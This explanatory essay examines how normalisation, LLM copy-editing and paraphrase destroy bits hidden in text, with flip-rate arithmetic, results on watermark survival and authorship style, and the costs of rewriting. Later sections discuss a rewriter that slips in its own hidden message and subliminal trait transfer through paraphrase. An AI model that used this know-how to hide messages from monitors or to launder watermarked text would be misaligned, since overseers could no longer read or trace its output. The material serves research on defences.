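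Other censors cut text instead of rewording it. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford recount in *Provably Secure Steganography* that postal censors in the Second World War crossed out long strings of digits and often deleted harmless-looking sentences or whole paragraphs at random. A receiver who takes one bit from each sentence loses his place at the first missing sentence. Few people would accept such cuts to their mail in peacetime, so a warden today is more likely to use software that leaves the letter complete.

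### From fixed rules to full paraphrase

Normalisation, the mildest treatment, replaces variants with a standard form, so the sender's choice between them no longer carries any bits. Some variants are hard to replace safely. "Pearl Harbor" has to keep its spelling, "he's" may stand for "he is" or "he has", and a pair of commas can change whether all the drivers got paid or only some. A program that skips doubtful cases leaves places where bits can still be hidden.

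A rewriting rule can also disturb a channel it wasn't written for. The writer in the 1,000-word example uses about eight contractions in 50 sentences. If each is in a different sentence, expanding them adds a word to each of those sentences and flips 16 per cent of the bits hidden in sentence length. But a sender who expects this can agree with the receiver to count "don't" as two words, so that expanding it flips no bits.

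Copy-editing by a language model covers more cases, because the model can use context to choose between "he is" and "he has" when expanding "he's". It also makes changes that nobody asked for. For example, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* recorded a loss of pronouns after minimal edits.

The term "full paraphrase" can cover two different operations. *SemField* (2026), which presents a watermark based on meaning, distinguishes paraphrasing from a complete rewrite of the document, which destroys all sentence structure. A program that paraphrases one sentence at a time may keep the number and order of sentences, so a receiver can still match the third sentence to the third bit. After a complete rewrite, the receiver may no longer be able to match sentences to bits.

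van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, measured what such rewriting does to individual features. He gave 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked them to improve each story while preserving its meaning. Commas rose from about eight to 13 per story, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26 to 72 per cent. GPT-5.4 and Gemini merged clauses and ended up with four or five fewer sentences per story, while Claude split them and added nine. Asking the models simply to "rewrite" the story had almost the same effect.

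Changing the number of sentences especially damages a channel that depends on their order. Anderson and Petitcolas exploited the same weakness in marks hidden in sound recordings. They deleted one sample in 500 from classical music and duplicated about as many others. Nobody in their laboratory could hear the changes, but they were enough to confuse a typical marking scheme.

The table combines such measurements with inferences from how each method works. The measured figures for paraphrase are van Nuenen's averages. The figure for typing errors comes from Karpo and Chernodub's test on learners' essays, and the figure for pronouns under copy-editing comes from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*.

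| Feature | Normalisation by rule | Copy-editing by a language model | Full paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| British or American spelling | Removes the choice (inferred) | Mostly makes it consistent (inferred) | Removes nearly all of it (inferred) |
| Optional commas | Removes the choice where a rule applies (inferred) | Changes some (inferred) | 67% more commas (measured) |
| Contractions | Removes the choice (inferred) | Changes some (inferred) | 31% fewer (measured) |
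| Typing errors | Corrects non-words only (inferred) | Corrects 64–71% of learners' errors (measured) | Removes nearly all (inferred) |
| Odd or even sentence length | Survives unless a rule adds or drops words (inferred) | Changes some (inferred) | Sentences 7% longer, some merged or split (measured) |
| Register | Mostly survives (inferred) | 31–56% fewer pronouns (measured) | 9% fewer first-person pronouns (measured) |

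The measured figures show how often a feature occurred before and after rewriting. They don't give the flip rate, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a sender has hidden random bits in the contractions, so that half the sites have the short form. If contractions fall by 31 per cent, at least 31 per cent of those short forms have gone, which is about 15 per cent of all the sites. The flip rate could be much higher, because the model may also have contracted phrases that the sender wrote in full. Van Nuenen found that contractions became rarer in transcribed speech but slightly more common in recollections that were already formal.

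In the last row, minimal editing removed more pronouns than full rewriting did, but the two studies used different models, and one counted all pronouns in student essays while the other counted only first-person pronouns in personal stories. Even so, an assessor can't tell from the instruction how much a model will change, and has to test that model on the same kind of text.

### Measuring what is left

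To measure a flip rate, an assessor hides known random bits in ordinary texts of the right genre, runs them through the rewriter and decodes the result. A receiver who only guesses gets half the bits wrong, so a flip rate of 0.5 means that nothing is left. At any other flip rate e, a site with two equally likely forms keeps 1 − h(e) bits, where h is the same entropy function that gives the capacity of a site with an uneven baseline. Fifty sentences that each carried one bit in an odd or even word count then keep the following:

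| Flip rate e | Bits left in 50 sites (about) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 27 |
| 0.2 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.45 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

If one bit in ten is wrong, the payload shrinks by nearly half, because the receiver doesn't know which bits are wrong and the sender has to use many of the sites for error correction. Missing sites do less harm if the receiver can see the gaps. If fifty sentences carried one bit each and an editor deleted five, marking each gap, 45 bits would remain.

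The formula assumes that flips are independent, that a 0 is as likely to flip as a 1, and that the receiver can still tell which site is which. Merging two sentences breaks the last assumption, and a receiver who counts sentences does no better than guessing after the merge. An assessor should therefore record missing and extra sites separately from flipped bits. *SemField* similarly tests watermarks against insertion, deletion and reordering without paraphrase.

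A sender can protect a bit by repeating it and letting the receiver take a majority vote. The table gives the chance that the vote is wrong:

| Copies of each bit | e = 0.1 | e = 0.4 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 35% | 50% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 25% | 50% |
| 101 | almost never | 2% | 50% |

When e is below 0.5, correct copies outnumber wrong ones on average, and the majority becomes more reliable as the number of copies grows. At 0.5 the copies carry no information about the original bit, however many there are. Repetition also reduces the number of bits a text can hold. With 11 copies of each bit, 50 sites hold only four bits, and at a flip rate of 0.4 one of those four would typically still be wrong.

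When the flip rate is above 0.5, repetition makes the vote more reliably wrong. But a receiver who knows this can reverse every answer, so the warden gains nothing by pushing the rate towards 1. If he changed every "do not" to "don't" and every "don't" to "do not", every bit would flip and the receiver could still recover the whole payload. To remove the payload, he has to set every site to the same form or choose the forms at random.

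Even if rewriting leaves only a fraction of a bit in each letter, the total can matter over a long correspondence. At a flip rate of 0.45, the 50 sites in one letter keep about 0.36 bits, too little to be useful, but a thousand such letters keep 360 bits, enough for 72 letters of the alphabet. An assessor needs about 780 hidden bits to tell a flip rate of 0.45 from 0.5 in four tests out of five. The calculation is the same as for readers who are right 55 per cent of the time. If bits in the same text tend to flip together, the assessor needs more.

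The assessor should also try more than one way of decoding, because a receiver who knows which model rewrote the letters can study how it usually changes commas, and may recover bits that a simple count would miss. According to Yan and colleagues, researchers who hide bits in generated text increasingly publish error rates. No such figures appear to exist for bits hidden in spelling, commas and contractions when a language model rewrites the text.

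### Watermarks after paraphrase

Most existing measurements concern watermarks in a language model's choice of words. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) credits Sadasivan and colleagues and Krishna and colleagues with showing, from 2023 on, that paraphrase can let marked text escape detection. It also explains that the more preceding words a watermark uses to choose which words to favour next, the better the prose but the weaker the mark, because a change to any of those preceding words can erase it. Translating a text into another language and back weakens the mark in the same way.

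Later watermarks survive rewriting better, though still not well. *DMark* (2025) tested several watermarks for diffusion language models, which don't have to produce words from left to right. The detector still found 72.6 per cent of the texts with the best watermark after light rewording by DIPPER, a paraphrasing program from Krishna and colleagues, and 51.2 per cent after paraphrasing by GPT-5 nano.

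*OpenMarkX* (2025) compared two watermarks with the detectors set to flag about 1 per cent of unmarked text. After one paraphrase by Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, the detectors flagged 25 and 32 per cent of the marked passages, and after three rounds, 12 and 17 per cent. Both marks almost vanished when the attacker knew the detector's secret information and could pick the least suspicious of eight versions, but a real attacker would rarely have that much access.

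The same paper gives AUC scores of 0.84 to 0.90 for two watermarks after paraphrase by DIPPER. These look far better than 25 or 32 per cent at least partly because AUC (also called AUROC) averages over every possible threshold, including many that would flag far too much unmarked text. The paraphraser was also different, which may explain some of the gap. An assessor should ask for the share of marked texts found at a stated false-alarm rate.

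These results don't depend on paraphrases that ruin the text. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), paraphrasing by another small model cut detection to 34.9 per cent for text from one language model and 57.0 per cent for text from another. On a scale of similarity in meaning, where identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts 0, the paraphrases scored 0.63 against their originals, while two separate answers to the same question scored only 0.13.

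A watermark can survive a paraphrase that would garble a message, because the detector uses the whole text to answer one yes-or-no question. Suppose paraphrase leaves a flip rate of 0.4 at each of 198 sites. A detector that checks for one known pattern finds about 119 matches where chance would give 99, a difference of nearly three standard deviations. If a sender used the same sites for 18 bits, with 11 copies of each, about a quarter of the bits would arrive wrong. Roger and Greenblatt, who studied messages rather than watermarks, reported in 2023 that good paraphrase left even the best hiding schemes they tried with only a few bits per kilobyte of text.

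*LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized* (2026) describes PUPPET, a way to train a model to write text that a detector can recognise. Paraphrasing with DIPPER reduced the AUROC of ordinary watermarks by up to 49.2 points, but that of PUPPET by only 1.2. The researchers suggest that the model learns habits of style and sentence structure that paraphrase doesn't easily remove, though they didn't test this. If they are right, hidden bits encoded in register could survive rewriting better than bits encoded in synonyms, at least against a program like DIPPER that mainly changes the wording.

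### How much of a writer's style survives

A writer's natural habits resemble a weak hidden signal spread over many features, so authorship tests also indicate what rewriting leaves behind. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) trained two programs to recognise authors from their unedited writing, then tested them on rewritten messages. One counted short sequences of letters and words. The other, LUAR, turns an author's texts into a numerical profile and depends more on style.

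The main rewriter was a small version of the open model Qwen2.5, with instructions to rewrite for clarity and professionalism. LUAR's accuracy changed as follows:

| Texts | Authors | Before rewriting | After rewriting | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 50 | 81.5% | 15.0% | 2% |
| Workplace email | 20 | 71.3% | 18.8% | 5% |
| News articles | 25 | 71.0% | 70.0% | 4% |

The news articles are an exception because each journalist covered one subject, which the software could still recognise. GPT-4o mini and a Gemini model did nearly as much damage to the blogs and emails as Qwen did.

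Lighter editing left much more of the style intact. When the model corrected only grammar and spelling, the score of the recogniser that counts letters and words fell by five percentage points on the blogs, compared with 38.5 after the heavy rewrite. A conventional grammar corrector, which does not generate new text, lowered LUAR's score by 15 points instead of 66.5. A warden who wants to remove style therefore needs a heavy rewrite. A payload spread thinly over a writer's habits might survive a grammar check but not a rewrite meant to sound more professional.

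Pooling several messages helps only up to a point once they have been rewritten. With 20 blog authors, LUAR identified every author from eight original messages each, but with rewritten messages its accuracy levelled off near 50 per cent as more were added. A model that pushes everybody towards the same style makes a consistent change, which doesn't cancel out over many messages as random flips would.

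The remaining 50 per cent is still ten times what guessing would achieve. The recogniser was trained only on unedited writing, so a warden or receiver with samples of each author's rewritten messages might do better, but Malik and Awan didn't test that.

Van Nuenen tried to match each rewritten story to its original among the 300, using the variety of letter sequences and the average word length. He correctly matched 14.3 per cent of GPT-5.4's versions, 1.7 per cent of Claude's and 1.0 per cent of Gemini's, compared with 0.3 per cent expected by guessing. The choice of model affected the result about as much as the choice of instruction might, and a warden who measures the flip rate for one model can't assume that the next version will have the same rate.

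### What rewriting costs

A rewriter that removes hidden bits can also change what the writer said. In one example from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, a student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. The new sentence is grammatical but reverses the student's reason.

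Smaller shifts are common. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Depending on the model, between 37.5 and 64 per cent of the scientific paraphrases changed how certain the claim sounded. Across the study's rewriting tasks, most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. One radiology report gave a chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, and the paraphrase presented it as the cause, which could lead a doctor to treat the wrong illness.

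The percentages are approximate because another language model judged the certainty. It agreed with the average human opinion more closely than a typical human judge did, but the human judges agreed only weakly with one another. Instructions to preserve certainty reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Repeated paraphrase of medical text raises the certainty of more sentences. One Claude 4.5 model had done this to 20 per cent of the radiology sentences after one round and 40 per cent after five. A warden who runs three rounds to weaken a watermark, as in *OpenMarkX*, may therefore lose accuracy with each round.

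Rewriting can also remove numbers and names. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) examined 91,953 rewritten abstracts from 23 model versions. The rewrites stayed close to the originals by an automatic measure of meaning, but some numerals and capitalised terms were missing, more with some versions than with others. A high similarity score therefore doesn't guarantee that a rewrite has kept details such as doses and surnames.

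A careful reader is more likely to notice a missing figure than a wrong one. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) studied documents that models edited repeatedly. Deletion accounted for 70 to 73 per cent of the damage by weaker models, but only 22 to 27 per cent of the damage by Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Most of the remaining damage was altered content.

Rewriting damages the writer's voice because that voice consists largely of the same choices that can carry bits. Someone in van Nuenen's collection wrote after a breakup, "I'm absolutely broken", and GPT-5.4 expanded it to "I am absolutely broken". A warden who removes the choice between the two forms also removes what it shows about the writer's mood. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change by about a third. It also made GPT and Claude use contractions slightly more often than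 the original writers had, so it did not restore the writers' own usage.

Rewriting can also destroy evidence. Making all the apostrophes uniform would have erased the pattern at Genius, and the drivers would have lost their case if a program had inserted a comma after "shipment" in the Maine overtime law. Wardens usually need to leave quotations, contracts and statutes unchanged, but those passages can still carry hidden bits. If a dispute is possible, the warden should keep the original under restricted access, because the rewritten copy can't show what the sender wrote or whether the original contained a payload.

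### Whether to trust the rewriter

A program that applies fixed rules always produces the same output from the same letter, so anyone with the rules and the original letter can check the output. But a language model picks one of a great many possible paraphrases, and whoever controls the model can use that choice to hide a new message. A warden who uses the model to remove the original hidden message may then pass on the new one.

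One safeguard is greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, so that a second person can repeat the run and compare the results. Malik and Awan used it to make their results reproducible. But the same computation can still give different results on different machines, and Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding consistently increased the distortion of certainty. It also can't help if the model's makers built the payload into its most probable words.

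A rewriter may also pass something on unintentionally. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one language model picks up a trait from another model's text about something else. In their experiment, as summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the researchers told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a related "student" model on the numbers, which did not explicitly mention cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose the cat. The researchers found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a Qwen model.

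Unlike an agreed code, this method has no key, and nobody assigns a meaning to 845. The trait appears only after training, as a change in how the student behaves. The student doesn't decode a message, and the method can't deliver a word such as "midnight" to somebody who only reads the text. There are no individual bits to compare, so a flip rate has no meaning here. The only test is to train a student and see how its answers change.

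Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether the effect also works through paraphrase. A teacher model told to love a particular animal paraphrased ordinary text without changing its meaning. Students trained on the paraphrases chose that animal up to 19 percentage points more often, even when the text expressed dislike for it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeated the finding with tigers and a Llama model, using a stricter filter for anything related to the animal. It traced the effect to a single steering vector, a fixed quantity added to the model's internal signals.

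In both studies the model with the trait did the paraphrasing, so they show that a biased rewriter can add a trait to faithful text, but not whether a neutral rewriter would remove one already there. A warden can ignore added traits if only humans will read the letters, but if the rewritten text may later train another model, the warden can't rely on reading it to find out what the rewriter has added.

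Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

### The limit on active wardens

Even an honest and flawless rewriter can't remove everything. Hopper and colleagues worked out what remains by assuming the warden has known limits. For instance, he may reword a letter but not change what it reports. If he could replace any letter with any other, or if one replacement were acceptable whatever Alice had written, he could always send the same letter and nothing from her would get through. Otherwise, some information can pass.

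The warden's freedom, δ, is the largest probability that a single replacement would be an acceptable version of whatever Alice wrote. A scheme that has to work against every warden with that much freedom can't reliably carry more than log₂(1/δ) bits per letter, and the best schemes come close to this limit.

Suppose Alice writes to tell her aunt whether she will arrive on Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, each equally likely. The warden may rewrite every sentence but must not change the day. A letter that says Tuesday is an acceptable replacement for only a quarter of the letters she might have sent, so δ is ¼ and two bits can get past the warden.

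Those two bits are in the choice of day, not in the style. A perfect normaliser would turn every letter announcing a Tuesday visit into the same text, so no comma or contraction could carry hidden bits. Real paraphrasers fall short of this because their output still depends partly on the input's wording.

Repeating a bit can defeat a limited warden. In the simplest of their schemes, the key gives Alice and Bob two ordinary letters, one for 0 and one for 1. Alice sends the one for her bit, and Bob checks which of the two the warden could have turned into the letter he received. He can be misled only if the received letter is an acceptable version of both, which happens with probability at most δ. If Alice repeats the bit in n letters, he fails only if this happens every time, with probability at most δⁿ. For δ = ¼ and three letters, that probability is at most 1 in 64.

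Hopper and colleagues call this scheme "most likely impractical" and offer it as proof that such communication is possible. They also assume that the warden can't drop letters or change their order, though a real censor can do both. But the limit doesn't depend on how capable the rewriting software is. To remove the last two bits from Alice's letter, the warden would have to change the day, which would send her aunt to the station on the wrong day.
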